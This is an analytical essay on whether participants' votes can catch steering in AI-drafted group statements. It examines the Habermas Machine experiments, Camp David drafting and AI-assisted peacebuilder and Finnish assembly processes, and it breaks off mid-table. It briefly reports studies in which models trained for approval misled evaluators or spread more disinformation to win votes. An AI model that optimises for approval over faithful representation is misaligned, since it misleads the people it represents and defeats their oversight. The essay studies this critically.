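# Participant ratification of AI-drafted group statements as a check on steering

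## What participant ratification is and what it is supposed to catch

Participant ratification is the step in which members of a group approve or reject a group statement, which is a text issued in their name as what the group thinks or recommends. The statement may be one paragraph stating where five strangers agree on the voting age, or a book-length set of policy proposals.

Usually a person, a committee or an AI mediator drafts a group's statement, and the participants react to the draft. An AI mediator is a language-model system that drafts or revises group statements from what participants write. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe its job as producing statements that reflect common ground and are "intended for approval by the involved parties", so the design includes some form of sign-off from the start. Their main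 example is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system.

The convener is the body that commissions or runs the process in which the statement is drafted, and that sets the question, materials and rules. A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lot to learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Its convener is often a government or a parliament. Ireland's assembly and the French climate convention are well-known cases.

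Drafters and conveners can both steer, which means moving the outcome in a direction the participants did not choose, whether or not they intend to. Much steering works through framing, which is the choice of wording, emphasis, order and omissions that shapes how readers understand a text. Ratification is supposed to check steering by letting participants refuse a text that has drifted from what they think.

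### One statement from start to finish

Suppose a city council recruits forty residents for an online process with an AI mediator and asks them, "Should we lower the voting age to 16?"

By asking about only one remedy, the council has already made a large choice in which no resident had a say. If its worry was that few young people vote, it could have asked how to get more of them involved in politics, and people would have talked about registration, schools and youth councils.

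The briefing comes next. Whoever picks the experts and writes the background notes decides which facts participants have when they make up their minds. An AI assistant could also answer questions at this stage. Tessler and colleagues see promise in that, but they warn against designs that lead users to predetermined conclusions, and they think one-to-one coaching carries an extra risk of manipulation.

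The residents then write their opinions. They have the most control at this step, although they are answering the council's question with the council's facts in mind.

The mediator turns forty opinions into one draft. If it generates several candidate statements and selects one, steering can enter both when it writes them and when it chooses among them. Tessler and colleagues point out that even if votes are counted fairly, voters may feel that none of the candidate statements represents them. They also note that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. A mediator with that weakness would bias the draft against some residents even if nobody intended it. The company that trained the model and the people who wrote its instructions also influence what it writes and chooses.

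In the critique-and-revise round that follows, the residents comment on the draft, and the drafter decides what to do with each comment when producing a new version. A resident whose comment had no effect usually cannot tell whether the drafter ignored it or weighed it against thirty-nine others.

Residents then vote on terms the council has set, including whether they vote on the whole text or on each paragraph, what share of approval is enough, and whether anyone may propose changes. In an up-or-down vote, the text passes or fails as it stands. The council also controls the fallback, meaning what happens if the text fails. Residents may accept a statement they only half like if they expect a "no" to mean that no statement on the subject is issued.

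Finally, the council publishes the statement that the residents ratified. It also writes the headline and the press release, which they did not ratify, and it can quote just one of the statement's five paragraphs.

### Four faults in a draft

A ratification vote can easily catch a claim that members reject. Suppose the draft says the group wants 16-year-olds to vote in every election, when most residents supported this only for local elections. Each resident can check the sentence against her own opinion, which she knows better than the drafter does, and can point to the error.

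A shift of emphasis is harder to catch. The residents might accept every sentence in a statement where turnout gets the opening and three paragraphs, and the worry about pressure from parents and teachers gets half a line near the end. A resident may sense that the balance is off. To be sure, she would need to know how many others shared the worry, but in the procedure that Tessler and colleagues discuss, participants deal directly only with the mediator, not with each other. She must also decide whether poor balance is reason enough to vote down a text she otherwise agrees with.

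Omissions are hard for participants to catch because the draft contains nothing for them to disagree with. Suppose nine of forty residents wrote that schools should teach politics properly before the voting age changes, and the draft leaves this out. Each of the nine may notice that her point is missing, but she may well assume that only she made it and that a summary of forty opinions has to drop something. The other thirty-one have no reason to look for an argument they never saw. The problem grows with the size of the group. Tessler and colleagues say that it is hard to evaluate a statement that merges 1,000 opinions, even to tell whether the opinions in it are real or the model made them up.

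The last fault is steering through the question itself, which somebody framed before the participants arrived. A draft can report their answer to "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" with perfect fidelity and still not correct this steering, because it happened before drafting began. A "no" vote rejects only the drafted answer, so a resident who thinks the council asked about the wrong thing has no way to record that on the ballot.

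So a vote on a text should work best against false claims about what the group thinks, less well against skewed emphasis, and worst against omissions and loaded questions. A critique round makes omissions more likely to be caught, since people can ask for what is missing. But whether they notice an omission depends on whether they have anything besides the draft to compare it with.

### The single negotiating text

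The loop of draft, criticism and redraft is much older than language models. Mediators call it the single negotiating text, or the one-text procedure, and associate it with Roger Fisher, the Harvard law professor who co-wrote the negotiation manual *Getting to Yes*. Simmons, in *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*, credits Fisher with creating it. But Fisher's co-author William Ury, in a tribute published alongside that of Bordone (2013) in *In Memoriam*, recalls their colleague Louis Sohn describing an approach he knew from the Law of the Sea negotiations. Fisher and Ury, by this account, wrote it up for Cyrus Vance, the US secretary of state, before the Camp David summit of September 1978.

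*Overview of the One-Text Procedure* (Vantage Partners, 2002) describes a process in which one drafter or small team holds all the drafting authority. The drafter interviews each party about its interests, writes a rough version marked "for discussion only", and asks what would be wrong with something like it. The parties may criticise the draft but may not yet accept or reject any part of it. The drafter takes no edits from them and makes no promises about the next version. The rounds continue until the drafter can improve the text no further or time runs out. Then, for the first and only time, each party must say yes or no to the whole text.

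The drafter asks for criticism instead of concessions because a party that concedes gives something up before it knows what it will get in return. A party gives up nothing by criticizing a draft, and the drafter learns from the criticism what each side cares about. Fisher drew the underlying distinction, between inventing options and deciding on them, at a State Department conference whose papers appear in Bendahmane and McDonald's *International Negotiation* (1984).

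The procedure frees the parties from premature commitments by giving one drafter control of every word. Vantage Partners advise choosing drafters with no direct stake, but in their own example, a made-up dispute over a gas pipeline, the drafter is a vice-president at an energy company involved in the project. He arranges for an ally at another firm to support the effort, starts without asking the others' permission, and explains the method only after the first round of criticism has gone well. The group then agrees to continue. Seven rounds later he asks for a yes or no and adds that, if too few agree, he does not know what to do next. Nearly everyone accepts. The result may well be good for all of them, but they had discussed only his text since the first meeting.

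### Who held the pen at Camp David

President Jimmy Carter brought Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel to Camp David on 5 September 1978. He had prepared a list of the issues the summit had to confront, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Sadat opened with an Egyptian proposal. Begin told Carter that it "smacks of a victorious state dictating peace to the defeated", and after two days of quarrels he and Sadat stopped negotiating face to face. Carter then told each of them that the Americans would write a text.

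Harold Saunders, an assistant secretary of state, drafted the general framework on 9 September. Carter gave the drafting team a list headed "Necessary Elements of Agreement", according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Camp David Negotiations*, and three days later he handwrote a separate draft on the Sinai peninsula.

The order in which people saw the framework mattered. According to the State Department chronology in the Office of the Historian's *Draft Summary of Meetings*, the Americans gave it to the Israelis on the afternoon of 10 September, argued over it with them from half past nine that night until three in the morning, and revised it before Carter took Sadat through it. An Egyptian official, Ahmed Maher, told the US ambassador to Egypt, Hermann Eilts, that his delegation now regarded it, "rightly or wrongly", as a joint US-Israeli paper. Eilts answered that the Americans had rejected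 many of the Israeli suggestions. Maher acknowledged this but said the text would have been much easier to accept if the Egyptians had seen the first version at the outset. Carter showed the Sinai draft to Sadat first, and Sadat asked for two changes.

At Camp David, a participant caught an omission in an American draft. Saunders's *Draft Text Prepared by the Assistant Secretary of State* had included a ban on building new Israeli settlements or expanding existing ones while negotiations lasted. Two days later, the Egyptian foreign minister, Mohamed Kamel, found no reference to settlements in the version he received. He raised this with Vance that evening, according to an American summary of their meeting reproduced by the Center for Israel Education. Vance replied that the Americans had left the subject out on purpose, hoping to settle other matters with Israel first, and assured Kamel that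 the paper would include suitable language by the time they left Camp David.

In an interview published by ADST, a diplomatic oral-history association, Eilts recalled that the framework went through 18 drafts, became more ambiguous along the way, and ended with nothing about the future of settlements in the West Bank or Gaza. Carter believed that Begin had orally promised a long settlement freeze, but the letter Begin sent the day after the signing offered three months. Participants were still disputing the promise 25 years later, and according to the Center for Israel Education's account of their reunion, there was no written record to settle the dispute.

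Kamel noticed the omission because he knew what earlier American statements had contained and had a staff to help him compare. Few members of a citizens' assembly, and even fewer users of an AI mediator, have similar knowledge or support. Even so, Kamel lacked the power to restore the clause. Sadat signed over his delegation's objections, and Kamel resigned.

The Palestinians, whose future took up much of the framework, had no delegation at the summit and so had nothing to ratify. Saunders later told the State Department conference that defining a problem is "a profoundly political act". He said that in the 1940s the problem was seen as two peoples claiming one land, but after 1949 it was seen as a conflict between states, with the Palestinians as refugees. Ury objected that parties do not need a common definition. Egypt saw a problem of sovereignty and Israel one of security, and in his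 view that difference made the deal possible. He may be right about the two governments that signed, but his point does not help a group that the working definition has excluded from the talks.

Camp David also didn't strictly follow the one-text manual. On 13 September Carter spent most of the day redrafting the framework with an Israeli lawyer, Aharon Barak, and an Egyptian adviser, Osama el-Baz, and both delegations kept proposing changes to the wording until nearly the end. Both leaders could also walk out. On 15 September Sadat decided to leave, and Carter had to talk him into staying. On the last day Begin objected so strongly to an American side letter on Jerusalem that the Americans rewrote it to refer to their earlier statements without repeating them.

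### Veto or seal of approval

On one view of ratification, those last episodes are typical. A drafter who needs participants' approval has to write something they can accept, so the power to refuse mostly takes effect before the vote, by deterring drafters from submitting statements that participants would reject. Rejections will therefore be rare.

The rival view is that ratification is mostly a seal of approval. People vote late, after others have settled the question and the contents of the text, and they compare the text with a fallback that may be worse. Political scientists' formal models of agenda setters, the people who choose what goes to a vote, raise a similar worry. Participants also have less leverage than Sadat had at Camp David, where he could end the summit by going home. One resident among forty can only click "no", and the council will still control the question and the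 press release.

High approval rates fit both views equally well, because people may approve a statement either because the drafter listened to them or because they tend to approve any finished text. Telling the two apart requires evidence about whether criticism changes a draft in the direction the critics wanted, whether people reject a text that someone has quietly altered, and what they do with a text when they have the right to amend it.

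## Critique-and-revise rounds in the Habermas Machine experiments

Some of the most detailed evidence on whether criticism changes an AI-written draft comes from the Google DeepMind team that built the Habermas Machine. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) report a series of experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. They named the system after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom they credit with the idea that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will agree.

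These results are old by the standards of the field. The team gathered its data in 2023 with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. In 2026 Tessler and colleagues themselves called the part of the system that predicts people's preferences "relatively small and dated", although it had predicted them better than a much larger off-the-shelf model, mainly because they had trained it for that one job. Models have improved a great deal since the experiments, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current systems, but the problems with the design don't depend on the model's age.

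### From five opinions to one statement

Participants worked in groups of about five and considered three questions in an hour. They never spoke to one another. For each question, everyone first spent five minutes privately writing an opinion, usually a short paragraph with a position and some reasons. They knew an algorithm would write the group statements.

The machine has two parts, both built from Chinchilla. A generative model takes the question and all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements. A smaller reward model then uses each member's opinion separately to predict how that member would rank the 16. The machine counts these predicted rankings as votes, and only the winning statement reaches the group. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that at this stage the machine infers what members want instead of asking them.

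The machine repeats the exercise to get several winners, and the members rank those themselves. They also rate how strongly they endorse each statement and how good its argument is. Each member then privately writes a critique of the top-ranked statement. The machine uses the critiques, the statement they critiqued and the original opinions to write and select new statements. Members rank these, then choose between the top-ranked statements from the first and revised rounds.

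A small invented example shows how the count works. Suppose the machine has written three candidates on the voting age. Statement A would lower it to 16 for all elections, B would lower it for local elections only, and C would keep it at 18. The reward model predicts these rankings:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | A | B | C |
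| Cal | B | C | A |
| Dee | C | B | A |
| Eve | C | B | A |

The machine uses the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the candidates two at a time. B beats A by three to two, because Cal, Dee and Eve rank it higher. B also beats C by three to two, thanks to Ana, Ben and Cal. So B wins, even though it is the first choice of only one member and would have come last in a simple count of first choices. (Sometimes the comparisons run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The method then compares chains of victories and treats each chain as only as strong as its narrowest win.)

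The rule also works well with near-copies, which matters when one model writes every candidate. If the machine had produced two versions of A, they would have split Ana and Ben's support in a count of first choices. Under the Schulze method, B would still beat each version, so the result would not change.

Now suppose the reward model wrongly predicts that Cal would rank C first, B second and A third. C then beats both rivals by three to two. The group sees C and may never see B, which would have won if the model had predicted Cal's ranking correctly. Repeating the simulated election gives B more chances, but a model that makes a wrong prediction from Cal's paragraph once will probably do so again. Cal cannot object to the error because he sees only the winning statements.

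In 2026 Tessler and colleagues acknowledged that no model is likely to predict preferences perfectly, and that it is hard to ensure its errors don't subtly bias the output. They also said that their only measure to make the candidate statements diverse was to stop the machine from proposing exactly the same statement twice. The Schulze method prevents near-copies from splitting the vote, but it can't add a view that is missing from all 16 candidates.

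The members' votes decide which of the machine's statements becomes the group's, but the procedure gives them no way to decide that the group has no statement. Even if a member dislikes every statement and rates them all low, one of them will win. The experiments therefore tested a choice between drafts by a single drafter, and a rejected draft could only be replaced by another of its drafts. Tessler and colleagues now describe the machine's outputs as proposals that people may approve or reject, which would require a vote that the experiments did not include.

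The members also did not choose the questions. The team wrote 175 of them as examples, had Chinchilla generate 10,000 more in the same style, and screened these down to about 5,500. Palomo Hernández objects in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the AI system thereby defined the political agenda. This seems harmless in a laboratory, where someone has to pick the topics.

### What the members preferred

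The experiment that drew the most attention compared the machine with human mediators. The team recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each to be the mediator. The mediators got some training and a bonus each time the group liked their statement best. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. This modest lead over amateurs applies only to first drafts, because the experiment had no critique phase.

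The team also asked 155 outsiders to judge the statements. The outsiders rated the machine's as clearer and more informative, better at capturing the majority's view, and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. But their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, even though group members endorsed the machine's statements more strongly.

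The figures for critique rounds come from three further sets of participants, 1,692 people in 349 groups in total. When members chose between the winning first version and the winning revised version, they preferred the revised one 68%, 64% and 66% of the time.

Those percentages alone don't show that the critiques improved anything. Participants may have wanted to believe that their effort in writing critiques was worthwhile, and they always saw the revised statements later. So Tessler and colleagues ran a control with 245 new participants in 50 groups, who wrote critiques as before and then ranked statements generated with and without access to those critiques. All the participants had made the same effort, and they still ranked the critique-informed statements higher. The difference remained after the team adjusted for length, because people tend to rate longer statements more highly.

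This control is the best evidence in the paper that a critique round does more than make people feel consulted. If members' critiques had not affected the revisions, the two sets of statements should have done equally well. But the result describes groups as a whole, and a revision can please four of five members by addressing their objections while leaving the fifth member's unaddressed.

In surveys after the sessions, participants usually reported feeling that they had influenced the outcome, and almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt a view. This is mildly reassuring, though they could not see what the machine had done with their comments.

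### Whether the drafts moved towards the critics

To find out whose views the statements reflected, the team used a sentence encoder, a program that turns passages into lists of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question, they encoded a plain "yes" and a plain "no", drew a line between the two, and measured how far along it each opinion or group statement fell. The position of a member's opinion on the line correlated reasonably well (0.64) with her own rating of the issue.

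Next they worked out what mixture of majority and minority opinions would put a statement where it actually fell. If the minority's weight is *w*, then

position of statement = *w* × (minority position) + (1 − *w*) × (majority position).

Minorities made up 29% of group members on average. Their weight in the first drafts matched that share, at 0.29, and rose to 0.36 after the critiques. If the majority's opinions are at 1 and the minority's at 0, the typical statement moved from 0.71 to 0.64.

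The shift toward the minority is small but welcome. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first draft appeals to the majority, the minority criticizes it, and the machine revises it to better reflect the minority's views. This is plausible and fits the control experiment. However, the weights describe only the resulting statement and don't link the change to anyone's comment. Members of the majority may also have asked for more balance.

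Critique rounds may matter more than the choice of model in the Habermas Machine experiments. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested AI summaries of 1,000 opinions at a time and found that every model represented minority opinions less well than the rest. The comparison is rough because those groups were far larger than the Habermas Machine's.

Tessler and colleagues raise the possibility of protecting minorities by changing how the simulated election counts votes. An experiment with the machine's predecessor suggests that this may do less than expected. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) compared two rules for choosing a statement. One picks the statement with the highest average predicted agreement, and the other is based only on the least satisfied member. The choice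 of rule made no reliable difference to the average or lowest rating. Bakker and colleagues note that the averaging rule had already raised the lowest ratings.

The 2022 study also tested omission directly by having the system write some statements from only three or four of a group's five opinions, without telling the members. Those whose opinions were left out agreed with the statement less than the others did, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same.

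So people do register, to some extent, that a text has passed them over. But the machine had ignored everything they wrote, and the cost was about half a point. Many who would have agreed with the statement would still have agreed somewhat, and a vote to approve or reject would have recorded the same "yes". (The gap may be small partly because another member had often made a similar point.)

### How opinions moved

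The process also changed some participants' minds. Tessler and colleagues measured this with an index of group agreement, the gap between the share of members on one side of an issue and the share on the other. A group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60 points. After the sessions, agreement had risen by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

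Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without any mediation, and their agreement did not change. Exposure to other views therefore doesn't explain the convergence, but reading a common statement probably does. The statement may show people a position they can share, or people may move towards any text presented as the group's view, whatever its merits. The team found similar convergence in rounds where participants had preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's, so the effect may come from this kind of mediation in general and not from AI.

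Members are supposed to catch a bad draft by checking it against their own opinions, but in these experiments the drafts seem to have changed those opinions, which complicates ratification. At the end of two-thirds of the rounds, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than what they had originally written. They would say this whether a faithful draft had taught them something or a slanted one had persuaded them.

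The issue is most acute in the team's virtual citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that recruits for such assemblies, found a group of 200 people that matched the UK population on age, ethnicity, region and other characteristics. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in spring 2023, without the expert testimony that a full assembly would have. Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the team could look for shifts that ran in the same direction across groups. The team found some evidence of such shifts on five of the questions.

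| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was weaker for the last three than for prisons and asylum, and the team called the whole analysis exploratory. Opinions on Brexit did not change. But support for easier asylum rose from 39% to 51%, which made it the majority position. If a government had convened this assembly, the headline would have been that citizens backed easier asylum after deliberating. Readers would want to know whether the drafter had contributed to the shift.

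### The two tests for steering

The team looked for steering in two ways, and both tests came out null.

In one test for drift towards the majority, the researchers calculated the fraction of statements seen by each group's members that fell on the majority's side of the group's median opinion. They checked whether groups with a higher fraction moved further towards the majority and found no significant relationship (a slope of 0.058, with a standard error of 0.07).

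In the other test, which used the assembly, the team calculated the fraction of statements on the "agree" side of the median opinion and checked whether it predicted how many members changed their view to "agree". Again the relationship was not significant (slope 0.11, standard error 0.07). Tessler and colleagues conclude that this is evidence against bias in the language model as the cause of the shifts.

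The evidence counts against this explanation, but only weakly. In the assembly result, the slope of 0.11 is compatible, given its standard error, with true values from about −0.03 to 0.25. If both quantities are proportions, as they appear to be, a group that saw only "agree" statements could have had up to 25 points more converts than a group that saw none, and the test might well have missed it. The asylum shift was 12 points, so the test could not rule out an effect as large as the shift it was meant to explain.

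Both tests also depend on differences between groups. If the machine had tilted its asylum statements slightly and equally in every group, all the groups would have drifted the same way, but those with more "agree" statements would have had no reason to drift further than the rest. The team did find a common shift across groups, but good arguments would also produce one. Having another drafter handle the same questions with similar people would help separate the two explanations, but the assembly did not include this comparison. A large tilt seems unlikely, at least on the yes-or-no question, because 96% of the group statements fell within the range of the members' own opinions.

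The more basic limitation is that both tests use only a statement's position on a line from "no" to "yes". Two statements can favour easier asylum equally while one talks about safety and duty and the other about labour shortages. They would get much the same score but could lead a reader to quite different policies. Tessler and colleagues made a related point in 2026, calling the measure imperfect because common ground often involves new framings that go beyond a blend of the original opinions.

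Omissions are just as hard to find this way. Bakker and colleagues print an example about whether to lower speed limits, which they say they chose at random. One participant was happy with the higher limits but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. Another wanted lower limits because of pollution, fuel use and road deaths. The third was mostly content and liked the reduced limits around schools and parks. The machine wrote that current limits were appropriate and that there should be stricter enforcement and more education about the effects of speeding.

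The machine had added education, which nobody had mentioned, and dropped the idea of cutting limits in built-up areas, which two of the three participants had reason to support and the third might have accepted. On a scale from "no" to "yes", the statement would probably score as a mild "no", which looks like a reasonable compromise for this group. The score would not show either change. All three participants might still have approved the text, since each could find something of their own in it. The 2022 system used here had no critique round. One could well have helped, because the first participant knew what he had asked for.

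At a talk reported in the GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), Tessler and Bakker, two of the Habermas Machine's designers, acknowledged that the system might favour majority opinions, and that this could be hard to detect if the ranking and refinement were not fully transparent. Experiments that tested other systems for steering have since found it. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), for instance, AI facilitators shifted how groups divided money between charities.

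### Endorsement as the training target

Even a perfect test for slant would leave a problem with the main finding, that members endorse what the machine writes, because DeepMind built the machine to win endorsement. The 2022 paper describes its goal as statements that "maximize the expected approval" of a group. For the later reward model, the team collected people's rankings of earlier statements, broke them into pairs, and trained the model to predict which of two statements a given person would prefer. The simulated election then picks the candidate statement that does best on those predictions. Tessler and colleagues report that this selection step raised endorsement more than any other part of the system.

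A vote is a useful check if people approve faithful drafts more often than unfaithful ones. Suppose half of all drafts are faithful, and members approve 80% of the faithful ones and 30% of the unfaithful ones. Approval then raises the chance that a draft is faithful from 50% to 73%. But suppose a drafter has learned what people approve, and members approve 90% of its faithful drafts and 75% of its unfaithful ones. If half its drafts are faithful, approval raises the chance only from 50% to 55%.

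These invented numbers omit a point in the machine's favour. Representing people accurately is a good way to win their approval, so training for endorsement may also make drafts more faithful. If it raises the share of faithful drafts from half to 80%, an approved draft is faithful 83% of the time. That is better than before, but the vote adds only three percentage points. The machine may deserve trust in that case, but the evidence for trusting it would have to come from something other than the vote.

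Evidence from other tasks suggests that training a model for approval can pull it away from accuracy. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. Human approval rose by 9.4% on a question-answering task and 14.3% on a programming task, while correctness barely improved. Evaluators became more confident in wrong answers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had language models compete for votes in simulated elections. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

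The Habermas Machine only loosely resembles either case. It doesn't compete with a rival, and choosing the best of 16 candidates optimizes a text less than long training against human ratings would. Its judges know their own opinions, so they can reject a draft that plainly contradicts them. When they assess whether a draft is balanced or leaves something out, though, they are in much the same position as the evaluators in the programming task, who had to approve work they could not fully check.

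The machine's manner may lower their guard further. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, warns in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that people who think of AI-written statements as neutral may examine them less critically. He offers this as a risk and has no measurements of it. Among the machine's critics more generally, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), a recurring complaint is that endorsement is not enough, and that participants must also be able to trace and contest how a text represents them. (Some of them also dispute that deliberation should aim at agreement in the first place.)

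The designers can reasonably reply that endorsement is not their only evidence. Members preferred statements the machine wrote after reading their critiques, and the revised drafts gave more weight to the minority. In the 2022 study, people agreed less with statements that left their opinions out. A machine that had only learned to write pleasant, generic paragraphs would have produced none of these results. They show that what members write affects the text, but not that the text is complete or balanced.

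Tessler and colleagues also argue that endorsing a statement need not mean agreeing with all of it. Members may accept it as the outcome of a fair process, or as an account of a "settled disagreement" that sets out where people differ. This is probably true of some participants, although the endorsement question asked whether they personally agreed with the statement. But members who never read each other's opinions cannot easily judge whether a statement describes their disagreement fairly. The outsiders who judged fairness did not rate the machine's statements as fairer than the human mediators' statements.

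The reply also limits what a convener can do with the result. Bakker and colleagues warned in 2022 that someone might present a machine-written consensus as unanimous or use it to justify actions it does not support. If forty residents approve a text because it describes their disagreement fairly, the council cannot honestly announce that they agree on the issue.

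## AI-drafted statements put to a vote outside the laboratory

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments chose between drafts that nobody planned to use. In 2024, by contrast, a language model drafted demands that the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of civil society peacebuilding organisations, wanted to put to governments. The people in whose name the model wrote could vote against each demand. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the process, which ALLMEP convened and which ran from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza.

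More than 100 peacebuilders took part, in three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. Each group first went through the process separately. About 120 people then joined a final round with all three groups.

### Who handled the text at each stage

The organisers drafted the questions, and reviewers from both sides checked the wording before participants saw it. Two topics in the joint round were chosen because ALLMEP and its members could use the results. Demands to world leaders would help ALLMEP's lobbying, and messages to the region's residents would help its members' public campaigns.

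Participants answered anonymously in their own words on Remesh, an online discussion platform, and voted on each other's answers. Nobody could vote on all of them, so software estimated the missing votes. A technical team, based largely in the US and UK but with Israeli and Palestinian members, then used two formulas to shortlist answers. One kept answers that had enough support in whichever group liked them least. The other came from Community Notes, the feature on X that shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

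OpenAI's GPT-4 models extracted the distinct ideas from the shortlist and wrote a clean version of each, staying close to the participants' phrasing. Native speakers compared these drafts with the original answers. A stakeholder group with members from all sides could keep asking for changes until it considered the statements fair. Konya and colleagues do not say who chose this group or how often it asked for changes.

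Finally, all the participants voted on every statement, so no votes were estimated this time. They marked how far they agreed with each one and ranked them. Participants had supplied the raw material and could refuse any finished statement, but only a small panel could amend one.

| Statement | Agreement in the least supportive group |
|---|---|
| *To world leaders* | |
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% |
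| Recognition of both sides' trauma | 90% |
| International fund for a comprehensive solution | 93% |
| Civil society's inclusion in peacebuilding talks | 94% |
| Global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% |
| *To residents of the region* | |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% |
| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | 92% |
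| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% |
| Build a regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% |

### What was left for the vote to test

These figures are impressive for that summer, but the process made high figures likely. The model worked only from answers that seemed to have support on all sides, and largely the same people who had supported those answers voted at the end. Faithful rewrites of the answers should have done well, so the vote mostly tested the rewriting, and the drafts passed that test. Konya and colleagues see the vote's purpose in much the same way. They wanted a simple count, free of AI, because both the model and the human experts could have introduced errors or bias.

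The vote could not restore anything that the shortlist had removed. If one group considered an idea vital and most of another rejected it, the idea would probably never have reached the model. The joint reviews covered the questions, the finished statements and the results, but not the shortlist. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that people on different sides agree more easily on bland statements than on concrete ones, so selecting for agreement favours blandness. Everyone can support an international fund if the text leaves out who pays for it. (The statement on occupation is hardly bland, though, and it still got through.)

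Konya and colleagues also do not report how many statements went to a vote or whether participants rejected any. They published only some of the results, and no figures for individual groups, to avoid giving anyone material for stirring up division. A few rejected statements would have been better evidence that the check works than ten successful ones.

Voters could not see everything that influenced the text. In the separate rounds, the model's instructions included sample "outcomes" to show the style, and the same samples appeared in Hebrew and Arabic. One described lasting peace and security in the region, and another described everyone as safe and full of love and hope. The organisers later compared the groups' visions of the future and found that they shared safety and prosperity. Peacebuilders would probably have said such things anyway, and the native speakers checked the drafts against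 what people had written. But giving the model the same hopeful examples for both sides could make their visions sound more alike than they were, and participants who saw only their own group's statements could not notice this.

Translation raises a similar problem. In the published English and Arabic versions of the statement on occupation, people must "demand" its end, while the Hebrew verb is closer to "call for". The difference is small, but each voter approves the version she reads, so a high vote in every group cannot show that all the groups approved the same text.

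Approving a sentence also does not settle what it means. In the first round, the Israeli participants' red lines for the other side included any "justification" of the 7 October attack. When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders reviewed the results, there was strong concern that this would stop people from explaining why the attack had happened. The group agreed that calling the attack morally right crossed the line and analysing its causes did not. This was sensible and probably made the joint dialogue easier, but it meant that a few people decided how to interpret a sentence that came from many more.

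After the joint vote, the five demands to world leaders became a letter from "a united body of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders". It ends with the statement that history will judge those leaders. Konya and colleagues report votes on the demands but none on the letter. In their table of results, one demand is for civil society's inclusion in "peacebuilding discussions". The letter changes this to "all peacebuilding and diplomatic discussions", which is a broader demand. The table may abbreviate the text that people voted on, but if it doesn't, someone widened the demand after participants had ratified it.

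Nobody compared the ratified statements with a set that someone else had drafted from the same answers. In a series of small blind tests, native speakers compared statements produced with different versions of the model's instructions, and preferred those from instructions written in their own language. This helped the organisers choose a setup, but all the drafts came from the same model, and the participants were not the judges. A human mediator might have written ten quite different statements that also won 90%. Konya and colleagues call their work a case study, not research, and say that controlled experiments were not feasible in the circumstances. The model's clearest contribution was speed, since it did in hours a kind of synthesis that can take negotiators months.

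### Finland's energy assembly

In January and February 2025, researchers at the University of Turku and the Finnish Environment Institute ran a citizens' assembly on household energy use. The 54 members met for six days, two of them online, to list the main facts about Finland's energy system and recommend policies to two ministries. *Tekoäly puntaroivan kansalaiskeskustelun tukena* (Jäske, Leino and colleagues, 2025), the researchers' account in Finnish, covers the assembly and its use of ChatGPT.

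ChatGPT had a smaller role here than the model did in the peacebuilders' process. It condensed the members' 27 draft facts into no more than ten and sorted more than 120 draft recommendations under headings. Members then edited both in small groups. They voted on the facts and kept eight, then voted on the recommendations one by one on paper and kept 22. They approved the whole statement unanimously by a show of hands.

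The unanimous vote is weak evidence about AI drafting, because the members had rewritten so much of the text by then. It may also be weak evidence of their enthusiasm. In a survey at the end of the same meeting, they rated the recommendations about 6.4 out of 10 on average for usefulness and 6.3 for truthfulness. The standard deviation on truthfulness was 3.9, so some members must have given very low marks. Yet none of them voted against the statement, perhaps because they thought it good enough, or because they found it awkward to object in front of everyone after six days of work. The peacebuilders had less reason to worry about objecting, because they voted anonymously.

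The members also approved a slightly inaccurate account of how they had produced the text. According to the statement's introduction, the participants wrote the facts and recommendations entirely themselves, and AI only grouped the draft versions. But Jäske and colleagues describe ChatGPT condensing the draft facts as well. The error is minor because the members later made their own edits, but false claims about their own work should be the easiest for them to catch.

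#### What members and facilitators thought

The assembly did include a comparison with and without AI, but only for the questions that members put to experts. ChatGPT condensed the questions at the first and third meetings. At the second, small groups wrote and chose their own. Members rated the questions from 0 to 10:

| Were the questions... | First meeting (AI) | Second meeting (members) | Third meeting (AI) |
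|---|---|---|---|
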